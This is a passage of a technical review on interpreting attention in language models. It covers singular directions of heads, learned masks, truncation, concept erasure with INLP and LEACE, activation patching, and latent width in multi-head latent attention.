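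To test the components, they measured the mover head's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". Removing the best-scoring component from one inhibition head usually reduced this difference by 7–14%. When they kept only one component in each inhibition head, the difference fell from about 0.7 in the intact model to 0.3 with the best-scoring components and 0.04 with those that had the largest singular values. As with low-variance directions, a component's singular value was a poor guide to its importance.

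When an inhibition head's output was replaced with multiples of its dominant direction, scaling one way made the mover head avoid whichever name came first, and scaling the other way made it avoid the second. The channel therefore encodes the order of the names rather than the names themselves.

The same mechanism seems to limit how well the model handles longer lists. In another task, the model read a list of objects, then the same list shuffled with one object missing, and had to name the missing object. Setting three inhibition components by hand raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, accuracy after this intervention was about 51%, roughly the unaided model's level with four. The researchers chose the settings according to the position of the correct answer, so the experiment shows that the channels can steer the model, but not that the model could produce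 these settings on its own.

A similar single-component channel appeared in Pythia-160M. Merullo and colleagues caution that RoPE prevents a clean calculation of the score. The method should still work for the content part of MLA's scores, because that part involves no rotation.

### Learning which directions a task needs

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, used an optimizer to choose the directions. They decomposed both products of every head in GPT-2 Small, along with the two matrices of each feed-forward layer. They appended a constant 1 to every input to include the bias terms. This gave 37,020 singular directions.

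Each direction has a mask $m_k$ between 0 and 1 that multiplies its singular value. The model's own weights stay frozen while training chooses the masks to minimize

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[\,p(y \mid x)\ \|\ p_m(y \mid x)\,\big] + \lambda \sum_k m_k$$

The KL divergence measures how far the masked model's predictions $p_m$ are from the original predictions $p$, and the penalty on the masks favors solutions with few directions. In the value-output and feed-forward matrices, the masked-out part of each signal is replaced with its counterpart from an altered prompt with a different answer, which keeps the activations realistic. In the query-key products, the masks only shrink the channels.

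The three tasks were the "John and Mary" task, completing a date range with a later year, and choosing "he" or "she" for a named person. A direction counts as kept if its mask is above 0.01:

| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Exact match | Accuracy, masked vs. original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 8.7% (about 3,200) | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.70 vs. 0.79 |
| Years | 4.8% (about 1,800) | 0.23 | 0.33 | not applicable |
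| Pronouns | 3.2% (about 1,200) | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.75 vs. 0.77 |

Exact match appears to be the share of prompts on which the masked and original models make the same prediction. If so, the masks preserved the model's pronoun choices well but changed two thirds of its years. Many of the changed years may still be acceptable, since any later year is correct. The 3,200 directions are a small share of the total but still far too many to inspect one by one.

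The pronoun task shows why a strong channel can be irrelevant. A copying channel in layer 11 had a singular value of 22.07 and wrote towards words such as "her" and "herself", but its mask was almost zero. Its average activation was 0.755 when the right answer was "he" and 0.774 when it was "she", so it could not help the model choose. A channel in layer 10 had a singular value of only 9.15, but its activation changed from −0.27 to 0.65 between the two cases, and its mask was 1.

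Ahmad and colleagues also set the activations of the gender-related channels to their averages on prompts of the opposite gender. This changed 83.5% of "he" predictions to "she", but only 4.7% of "she" predictions to "he". Changing every "she" prediction to "he" required multiplying the singular values by five. The channels clearly influence the pronoun, but fully controlling it took much stronger signals than the model's own.

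Within one name-copying head, Ahmad and colleagues found matching channels that seemed to have different functions. One responded to the first token of a text. Another gave names an average score of +3.52 and action words such as "went" −4.44. A third favored names, often more strongly at their first mention. They conclude that one head performs several separate functions, but acknowledge that they have no formal justification for equating singular directions with functions. Their masks can only strengthen or weaken singular directions, so the optimizer could not have found a better set of directions if one existed.

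### When singular vectors match features

In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) looked for the missing justification for using a head's singular vectors to identify features. To work with known features, they added an attention head to the toy model that Elhage and colleagues used to study superposition. In the basic version, 20 features share 10 dimensions. The model has to reconstruct each token's features, and the head has to attend when the querying token contains one chosen feature and the key token contains another.

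Without the head, the features formed ten pairs pointing in opposite directions. With it, the head's leading singular vectors lined up with the two chosen features, which also became perpendicular to all the others. The result held for 20 pairs of chosen features in a model with 100 features and 50 dimensions, where the singular values followed the importance of each pair in the training target.

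Their first theorem gives the matrix that training produces for a single pair of features $x_1$ and $y_1$:

$$\Omega^\star = \alpha \left(\Sigma_X^{-1} x_1\right)\left(\Sigma_Y^{-1} y_1\right)^\top, \qquad \Sigma_X = XX^\top, \quad \Sigma_Y = YY^\top$$

The columns of $X$ and $Y$ are all the features that can occur in the querying and key tokens, and $\alpha$ sets the scale. The inverse matrices tilt each singular vector away from features that overlap with the chosen one. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$ are multiples of the identity matrix, and the singular vectors match the features exactly.

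The proof assumes that the training target is the attention pattern of a head that already has this form, and shows that the trained head must recover the form. This form is the least-squares solution for a head that should respond only to $x_1$ together with $y_1$. The theorem does not show whether training a language model pushes its heads towards such targets.

A second theorem covers unevenly spread features. It measures unevenness by the norm of $E_X$ in $\Sigma_X = \frac{N}{D}(I + E_X)$, for $N$ features in $D$ dimensions. If both sides of the head are equally uneven, the theorem meaningfully limits the misalignment only when this norm is below about 0.11. Franco and colleagues estimated the norm for GPT-2 Small using the 24,576 directions that a sparse autoencoder found at each layer, and got values from 10 to 55, so the guarantee does not apply to that model.

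Alignment might still hold where the proof fails. They tested this by stretching the toy model's features along one random direction and retraining the head. Even at values close to GPT-2's maximum, the average cosine between a chosen feature and its best-matching singular vector was above 0.75. This is better than chance, but even a random direction would have a best match of about 0.61, because the head had ten singular vectors in a ten-dimensional space.

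In heads with more feature pairs than dimensions, the most important pairs still had singular directions of their own, but the least important ones shared the direction with the smallest singular value. The head could then confuse a feature from one pair with a feature from another.

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Franco and colleagues tested indirectly whether singular vectors match them. If they do, and only a few features cause a head to attend to a token, a few channels should account for most of that token's advantage over the others. The researchers measured this advantage as the token's score minus the average score of the other tokens, and divided it among the head's channels.

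In twelve heads of Pythia-160M, tested on one prompt of the "John and Mary" type, the contributions became concentrated in fewer channels during training. One to four channels were typically enough to reach the full advantage. In several heads, the largest contributions came from channels with some of the smallest singular values. Few channels were also enough in most cases for GPT-2 Small, tested on 128 prompts.

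The number of channels needed can understate how many matter, because some contributions may be negative. If four channels contribute 10, 6, −5 and −6, the total is 5, and the first channel alone exceeds it. Franco and colleagues also used a direct measure of concentration, which avoids this problem.

In a control that randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, the concentration disappeared. This rules out the singular values as the explanation. But the rotated matrix no longer computes the trained head's scores, so the control doesn't show that singular vectors describe the trained head better than some other set of directions would.

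### Two features at 60 degrees

Singular vectors are perpendicular by construction, but features may not be. Take two features of unit length at an angle of 60 degrees, and a head that copies both equally strongly:

$$a = (1,\ 0), \qquad b = \left(\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad M = a a^\top + b b^\top$$

Multiplying out gives $M(a+b) = 1.5\,(a+b)$ and $M(a-b) = 0.5\,(a-b)$. The singular directions are therefore the sum and the difference of the features, with singular values of 1.5 and 0.5. The sum lies 30 degrees from each feature, and the difference lies 60 degrees from the line through each feature.

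If $a$ stands for people and $b$ for places, a researcher might conclude that the head has one strong channel for proper nouns and a weak one that separates people from places. Keeping only the strong channel, which has 90% of the energy, would make the head write the same vector for a person as for a place.

$a$ and $b$ give an exact description, and so do their sum and difference, so we can't tell from the weights alone which is more meaningful. Activations can help, because if tokens' vectors tend to vary along $a$ or $b$ separately, the features $a$ and $b$ describe the data better than the singular vectors do.

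When a head copies features with unequal strength, its leading singular vector can closely match one feature even if its other singular vectors match none. If the head copies $a$ four times as strongly as $b$, the leading singular vector is only 7 degrees from $a$, but the other is 37 degrees from $b$. A clear meaning for a head's strongest channel is therefore weak evidence that its other channels match features.

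By the formula in Franco and colleagues' first theorem, when only these two features are present, a head that should respond to $a$ but not to $b$ reads along a direction perpendicular to $b$ and 30 degrees from $a$. The direction that detects $a$ therefore differs from the direction that represents it. A linear probe's weights differ from the difference between class means for the same reason.

Training may make the relevant features perpendicular, which would answer the objection. This happened in the toy model, and a third theorem gives conditions under which it must happen. But the theorem includes an explicit penalty for overlap between features, and the toy model must reconstruct all its features, whereas a language model is trained only to predict text. If GPT-2 has thousands of features in 768 dimensions, they cannot all be perpendicular, but the features that one head uses could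 be, and alignment in that head requires only this.

Singular vectors don't reliably identify even perpendicular features if the features' strengths are nearly equal. When $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular and the head copies them equally strongly, $M$ is the identity matrix on their plane. Any two perpendicular directions in the plane are then valid singular vectors, and the software returns an arbitrary pair.

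Near-equality has almost the same effect. Compare how a small change to two matrices rotates their singular vectors:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.01 & 0.01 \\ 0.01 & 0.99 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0.01 \\ 0.01 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Without the off-diagonal entries of 0.01, the singular vectors of both matrices would be the coordinate axes. These entries rotate the vectors by 22.5 degrees in the left-hand matrix but by only 0.2 degrees in the right-hand one. A head with 64 channels probably has many singular values close to their neighbours, so a label for its 28th direction may no longer be accurate after a little more training. When singular values are close, interpreting the subspace that their directions span is safer than interpreting each direction separately.

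In MLA, the angle between two channels also depends on whether it is measured in the latent or in the residual stream. Suppose a down-projection is $\mathrm{diag}(10, 1)$, and a head reads the latent along the perpendicular directions $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. Ignoring normalization, these correspond to the input directions $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$, which are only 11 degrees apart. The two channels therefore read almost the same thing from the residual stream, even though they look independent in the latent.

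### Spectra during MLA training

Evidence on how MLA's attention matrices develop during training concerns singular values rather than singular directions. Jha and Reagen tracked the spectra of their 130-million-parameter models over 20,000 training steps, with a latent dimension reduced from 64 to 32. They analysed the product of the full query and key projections for standard attention, but only the up-projections for MLA. In the MLA version with a shared rotary key, which is the closest to DeepSeek's design, they used only the part that produces rotary queries and keys, so their results for that version leave out the content keys built from the latent.

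In standard attention, a large outlier appeared in layer 6 within the first 5,000 steps, and outliers then spread to deeper layers. The stable rank was about 120 in the first few layers but fell below 20 after about layer 5. A version of multi-head latent attention (MLA) that applies RoPE before the up-projection had an outlier in the same place, about a tenth as large. The version with a shared rotary key had almost none. Jha and Reagen conclude that sharing the rotary key prevents the outliers and that compression alone does not.

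The comparison is less clear than it looks because their threshold for an outlier depends on the shape of the matrix. Their formula gives a threshold of 4 for standard attention, about 35 for the version with early rotation and about 20 for the one with a shared key, so a value of 10 would count as an outlier only in standard attention.

Some of the figures also conflict with the description of the matrices. A matrix product with an inner dimension of 32 has at most 32 non-zero singular values, but Jha and Reagen report at least 60 outliers per layer and an average stable rank of about 45 for the version with early rotation. Both numbers are too high for a single such matrix. They might combine several heads, but Jha and Reagen do not say so.

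The placement of RoPE affected prediction. Perplexity was 27.72 with early rotation and 26.86 with the shared rotary key, when half of each head's dimensions were rotary. Making a quarter or three quarters of them rotary gave 27.02 and 27.07, and somewhat more energy in outliers. Standard attention had large spikes but did almost as well as the best MLA model. The version with early rotation had the highest stable rank of the three designs and the worst perplexity, so neither spikes nor rank predicted which model performed better.

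## Testing whether the model uses what the bottleneck keeps

A linear probe can detect a property that the model never uses. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a probe on BERT's last layer to detect the first word of a phrase. It was right 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. They then removed every direction that a linear probe could use to detect this property, and BERT's accuracy at predicting words went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much the removal reduced the model's performance.

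A property can pass through the down-projection merely because its direction overlaps with one that the layer needs, and the heads may rarely attend to the tokens that have it. Researchers probably cannot tell from the weights alone whether the model uses the property. In S and colleagues' model, the up-projection for keys turns 128 numbers into 8 × 48 = 384, so there is probably no latent direction that every head discards completely. To find out whether the model uses the property, researchers have to change the latent and run the model.

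### Truncation

The simplest change follows directly from an SVD. The researcher finds the top $k$ principal directions of a layer's latents, which form the columns of $V_k$, and replaces every latent with

$$\bar c + V_k V_k^\top (c_t - \bar c)$$

before the up-projections, where $\bar c$ is the average latent. If the predictions stay the same, the model did not need the other directions for the text in the test.

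It may still need them for other text. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using standard attention and truncating keys and queries rather than a latent. Their first models had two layers with one head each and a width of 32. They learned to complete sequences of balanced brackets, with 20 bracket types nested up to 10 deep. To close a bracket correctly, a model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The first layer computed the nesting depth at each position, and the second layer's head used the depth to find the matching bracket.

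Friedman and colleagues pooled the second head's keys and queries from 1,000 training sequences and computed their SVD. They then projected all keys and queries onto the top $k$ singular vectors before the head computed its attention. With only four dimensions, the truncated model made the same predictions as the original nearly 100% of the time when the pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the truncated model's predictions differed considerably from the original's. This gap also appeared on short unfamiliar patterns, so sequence length doesn't explain it.

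The original model was about 75% accurate on a harder test, with brackets nested more deeply than any in training. With eight dimensions, the truncated model made many of the same mistakes, but it also did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original succeeded. A researcher who studied only the truncated model would have underestimated how well the original generalizes.

The leading directions seem to encode coarse features, such as whether the depth is odd or even. When the truncated head attended to the wrong bracket, that bracket was usually an even number of positions from the right one. Finer distinctions between depths may lie in directions with less variance, which would fit Lampinen and colleagues' finding that variance is a poor guide to importance. The choice of text also matters, because an SVD of sequences at most 10 deep may discard a direction that only deeper sequences use.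 Friedman and colleagues suggest that including unfamiliar sequences in the SVD might narrow the gap in some cases.

Simplification can also make a model look better than it is. Forcing the second head to give all its attention to the highest-scoring bracket, a change that requires no data, produced a model slightly more accurate than the original on deep nesting.

They repeated the truncation on models with four layers and four heads per layer, which predicted the next character in Java functions. The truncated models agreed with the originals consistently more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, but more deeply nested Java caused no clear drop. The largest gaps were on closing brackets and repeated names, where a model has to find one particular earlier token. One head that behaved like an induction head stood out, because reducing its keys and queries from 64 dimensions to 16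 cut agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in an unseen language. These figures cover only characters that the original model predicted correctly.

Friedman and colleagues did not find this gap in every test. On an artificial language of commands, they found no gap when a familiar verb appeared in new combinations, and a small gap when sequences were longer than those in training. They also simplified only one component at a time.

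Later work has not answered this question for MLA. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) approximates whole attention heads with a single channel each and tests the approximations on held-out prompts. For one Llama head, the approximation's three highest-ranked tokens overlapped with the head's own top three by 75% on one dataset and 83% on another. However, the paper seems to fit a separate approximation for each dataset, so these results don't show whether an approximation would work on a dataset it wasn't fitted to.

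*Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (2026) offers a guarantee instead. For a text of $L$ tokens, let $\sigma_k$ be the singular values of the table of attention scores, after subtracting each row's average. Truncating this table to rank $r$ changes a token's attention weights $p_i$ by at most

$$\lVert p_i - p_i^{(r)} \rVert_1 \le \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{L}} \sum_{k>r} \sigma_k$$

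The constant $\beta$ is small if no singular vector concentrates on a few tokens. Each dropped term then changes any score by at most $\beta \sigma_k / \sqrt{L}$, and the total change in the softmax weights is at most the largest change in a score. The guarantee applies when the singular vectors and the scores come from the same text. Friedman and colleagues took their singular vectors from other text, as anyone who wants to explain a model's behaviour in general has to do.

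For MLA, unchanged predictions after truncation are weak evidence that the model doesn't use the dropped directions. S and colleagues' model was trained on code and mathematics before stories, so directions it doesn't need for stories may still matter for code. The heads may also find the right tokens using their rotary keys, which truncating the latent doesn't change. Comparing both the heads' outputs and the final predictions before and after truncation would show whether the layer was unaffected or later layers compensated for the change.

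### Erasing one property

Erasure removes the directions that encode a chosen property, however much variance they have. In an MLA layer, a researcher would fit the eraser to normalized latents, apply it before the up-projections, and measure how much the model's loss rises.

Elazar and colleagues called their version amnesic probing. They used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier for the property, removes the directions that classifier uses, and trains a new one on what remains. This repeats until a new classifier is at most one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common class.

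Any damage to a vector can hurt a model, so the experiment included two controls. One removes the same number of random directions. The other gives the model the property's true labels as extra inputs and fine-tunes the part of the model after the erasure. If performance returns, the loss of the property can account for the damage. The table shows accuracy in percent for BERT's last layer, which has 768 dimensions. Without removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

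| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

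The results for part of speech are the most convincing, because removing random directions did far less damage than removing the part-of-speech directions. The result for grammatical relations means little, because removing any 738 of the 768 directions ruins the model.

The null result for phrase boundaries came from tests in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing information about phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%. Both drops were slightly larger than after random removal. Erasing phrase boundaries from middle layers did more harm than erasing them from most other layers. A null result at one layer therefore applies only to the computation after that layer, and after BERT's last layer little remains except choosing a word.

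### Why the method of erasure matters

INLP can remove far more than the property. In the earlier example, the vector is $(u + y,\ u)$, where the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and $u$ is unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 10. INLP first removes the direction $(1, -1)$, which gives $y$ exactly, and both coordinates become $u + y/2$. A new classifier can still predict $y$ with 52% accuracy, which is above the stopping threshold, so INLP also removes the remaining direction, which erases $u$ entirely.

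*LEACE* (2023) introduces a more precise method, least-squares concept erasure. It relies on a proof that a linear predictor cannot beat a constant guess under any convex loss, such as cross-entropy, if and only if every class has the same average vector. One direction follows from convexity, because a linear predictor's average loss on a class is at least its loss on the class's average vector. If all the averages are equal, always giving the prediction for that shared average therefore does at least as well.

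Among all linear maps with a constant term that make the averages equal, LEACE finds the one that changes the vectors least in mean squared distance:

$$r(c) = c - M^{-1} P M\,(c - \mathbb{E}[c]), \qquad M = \Sigma_{cc}^{-1/2}$$

$\Sigma_{cc}$ is the covariance matrix of the latents, and this form requires it to be invertible. $M$ rescales the latents so that they vary equally in all directions. $P$ projects onto the directions that correlate with the labels after rescaling, and $M^{-1}$ reverses the rescaling.

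In the example, the formula subtracts $y$ from the first coordinate and leaves $(u, u)$. Deleting the first coordinate would also make the class averages equal, but it would change the latent about a hundred times as much in squared distance and harm any head that reads $u$ from that coordinate.

For $K$ classes, LEACE removes at most $K - 1$ directions. With 18 part-of-speech tags, it reduced the rank of BERT's vectors by 17, while 20 rounds of INLP reduced it by 360. The two methods also give different results for where BERT uses part of speech. INLP did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11, although probes predict part of speech best from earlier layers.

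Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment of Elazar and colleagues with both methods. In this table, each pair gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy after erasing the property and after removing an equal number of random directions:

| Property | INLP: erased, random | LEACE: erased, random |
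|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7, 4.7 | 86.8, 93.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.6, 4.9 | 71.0, 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 73.0, 90.2 | 90.2, 94.0 |

With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than erasing the property for two of the three properties. For grammatical relations, for example, this control removed 779 random directions, which span all 768 dimensions and leave nothing. LEACE removed only 41 directions, and erasing the property clearly hurt the model more than removing random directions did. BERT seems to use all three properties, but much less than the original figures suggested. Erasing the 12 coarse tags with LEACE lowered performance by about 4 points, compared with 32 in the original study.

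*LEACE* also reports much larger effects from erasing part of speech at every layer. It fits each layer's eraser after editing the earlier layers, because each edit changes what later layers receive. For LLaMA-7B, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random erasure left it at 0.69. An older linear method, which doesn't adjust for correlations between features, raised the loss to 3.24. For Pythia-12B, LEACE raised the loss from 0.62 to 3.20 bits. That is worse than the 2.66 bits from predicting tokens by their frequencies alone, so the edited model must have given high probability to wrong tokens as well as lost useful information. A large rise in loss may partly reflect how badly a model handles unfamiliar vectors.

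Removing the same number of random directions doesn't fully control for how much the vectors change. Directions that correlate with part of speech may have far more variance than random ones, so removing them would change the vectors more. A fairer control would also match the variance of the removed directions.

Some of S and colleagues' properties suit this test better than others. From a 128-dimensional latent, LEACE would remove at most 1 direction for characters, 6 for part of speech and 15 for the position bins. For token identity, which has 32,768 classes, it could remove all 128 directions and replace every latent with the average. An increase in loss would then show only that the layer depends on its latent.

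### When erasure has no effect

A model may use a property even if erasing it with LEACE changes nothing, because LEACE removes only what a linear predictor can use. In the earlier example where the signs of two coordinates jointly encode grammatical number, both classes have a mean of zero, so LEACE does not change the latent.

Even a single coordinate can hide information this way. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score may rank members of one class above those of another even when the class averages are equal. Suppose a coordinate is always 0 for plural nouns, but for singular nouns it is 1 nine times out of ten and $-9$ otherwise. Both averages are 0, so LEACE changes nothing, and a probe trained with the usual loss learns nothing. But if the two classes are equally common, a threshold at 0.5 classifies 95% of the nouns correctly.

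*Erasing the Wrong Thing* also distinguishes erasure over all the data from erasure within groups, which matters for attention because heads select tokens. If a direction points towards the plural for nouns and towards the singular for verbs, the two effects can cancel in the overall averages. A head that attends only to nouns could then still read grammatical number after erasure over all the data. Fitting a separate eraser for each group would prevent this.

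Even if the eraser works perfectly, the model may still get the property by other routes. When Elazar and colleagues removed the 12 part-of-speech tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, probe accuracy on later layers fell by only about 6 to 13 percentage points, so the later layers had largely recovered the property. They had edited the whole vector, whereas erasing a property from an MLA latent leaves it in the rotary keys and in the residual stream, where the next layer's down-projection can read it immediately. A null result is more informative if the researcher also erases the property from the rotary keys before rotation and from the latents of neighbouring layers.

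### Restoring a clean latent

Activation patching copies an internal vector from one run of the model into another. It can test for use without a probe or a list of labels. For an MLA layer, it would work as follows:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt and store its latents.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt of the same length, for example with a different name, and record how far the probability $p$ of the right answer falls.
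3. Repeat the corrupted run with one clean latent in place of the corrupted one, and let the layer compute keys and values from it.

The result is the share of the lost probability that returns:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the three probabilities are 0.8 in the clean run, 0.2 in the corrupted run and 0.5 after the restoration, recovery is 50%. S and colleagues left out the restoration when they computed their disruption score. Layer 12 contains all the induction heads but scored only moderately, and they suggest this is because those heads read information that other layers write. But the heads read it through layer 12's own latents at earlier positions, so restoring those latents would test this explanation.

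In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared probes and patching directly, but on the residual stream of models without MLA. They had 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families complete rhyming couplets, and looked for signs that the rhyme was already determined by the end of the first line. In the largest model of each family, a linear probe predicted the coming rhyme word clearly better from the newline token than from the first token of the second line.

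They patched in the opposite direction, from a corrupted run into a clean one. For example, if the first line ended in "fright", they replaced one token's vector with the matching vector from a line ending in "fear", then counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". In Gemma-3-27B, patching the newline at layer 33 switched the rhyme 63% of the time. In every other model, patching the newline had almost no effect, while patching the first line's last word usually switched the rhyme. The probes had therefore found rhyme information at the newline in models that showed no sign of using it there. Ma and Rui suggest that the newline may simply collect this information by attending to the rhyme word.

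The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts and has a 95% interval of 48% to 78%, but a separate method that used much more data gave the same pattern. Patching in zeros, or vectors from an unrelated sentence, rarely produced the target rhyme, so disturbing the model was not enough to produce it.

When attention heads are redundant, patching them one at a time can miss their effect. Ma and Rui found no measurable effect when they patched the newline output of any single Gemma head, and almost none when they patched the three heads that attended most to the rhyme word. Patching the top five together changed the rhyme 46% of the time. When they isolated the route from the rhyme word through these five heads, the rate was 57%, or 90% of the effect of patching the newline's whole vector.

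The direction of patching matters for the same reason. If two latents each hold a full copy of a name, corrupting one in a clean run doesn't change the answer, but restoring one in a corrupted run recovers the correct answer. If the model needs both latents, corrupting either one breaks the answer, but restoring only one doesn't recover it. A null result in one direction is therefore much weaker evidence that the model doesn't use a latent than a null result in both directions.

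MLA's rotary keys create another case where two parts are needed together. Suppose that in the clean run, the latent and the rotary key each add 3 to the right token's attention score, while the only other token scores 4. The right token then scores 6 and gets 88% of the attention. In the corrupted run, both contributions drop to zero and it gets 2%. Restoring the latent alone raises the right token's score to 3 and its attention to only 27%. The clean value is then available, but the head mostly copies from the other token. Low recovery here would not show that the latent was unimportant. Restoring the latent alone, the rotary key alone, and both together would distinguish an unimportant latent from one that needs the rotary key.

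### Training with a narrower latent

A researcher can also train new models with narrower latents and see when performance suffers. *Latent Multi-Head Attention for Small Language Models* does this on 100,000 synthetic children's stories. The paper describes its models as having 30 million parameters, but it lists the one in this comparison, with nine layers and a width of 512, at 53.9 million. Standard attention reached a validation loss of 2.147, and the latent versions reached:

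| Latent width | Loss with RoPE | Loss without RoPE |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 2.102 | 2.216 |
| 1/2 | 2.154 | 2.194 |
| 1/4 | 2.241 | 2.298 |
| 1/8 | 2.368 | 2.443 |
| 1/16 | 2.547 | 2.716 |
| 1/32 | 2.891 | 3.142 |

When both models used RoPE, halving the width raised the loss by 2.5% and perplexity by about 5%. The paper emphasizes that the half-width model with RoPE came within 0.3% of standard attention, but the standard model apparently had no RoPE, so those two models differ in both width and the use of RoPE.

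Small differences in the table may also be noise. Without RoPE, the half-width model did better than the full-width one, although the wider model can represent everything the narrower one can. The paper reports no repeated runs, so we can't tell how much of this is chance. With RoPE, the loss rises by 0.05, 0.09, 0.13, 0.18 and 0.34 with successive halvings. This looks fairly gradual until the last step, although the paper describes an abrupt transition around 1/16. The generated text does break down, becoming very repetitive at 1/16 and close to random at 1/32.

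These results show what width a new model needs, which can differ greatly from the width an existing model uses. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) tested a lens, a trained linear map that turns a middle layer's vectors into predictions. Truncating a finished lens to rank 64 increased its error, measured as KL divergence from the model's own predictions, by 54%. Training a lens at rank 64 from the start produced a different solution, with an error within 7% of the full lens's.

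An MLA model that trains well with 64 latent dimensions would not show that S and colleagues' model leaves half of its 128 unused, because the new model could learn to distribute the computation differently. For example, it could use the rotary keys to match content as well as position, or do more of the computation in other layers. The small-model comparison can't measure how much the rotary keys would help, because the paper describes no separate rotary path. Average loss also might not reveal a narrow failure. Most words in a children's story are easy to predict from nearby words, so a model could get worse at copying a name from far back without much change in the average.
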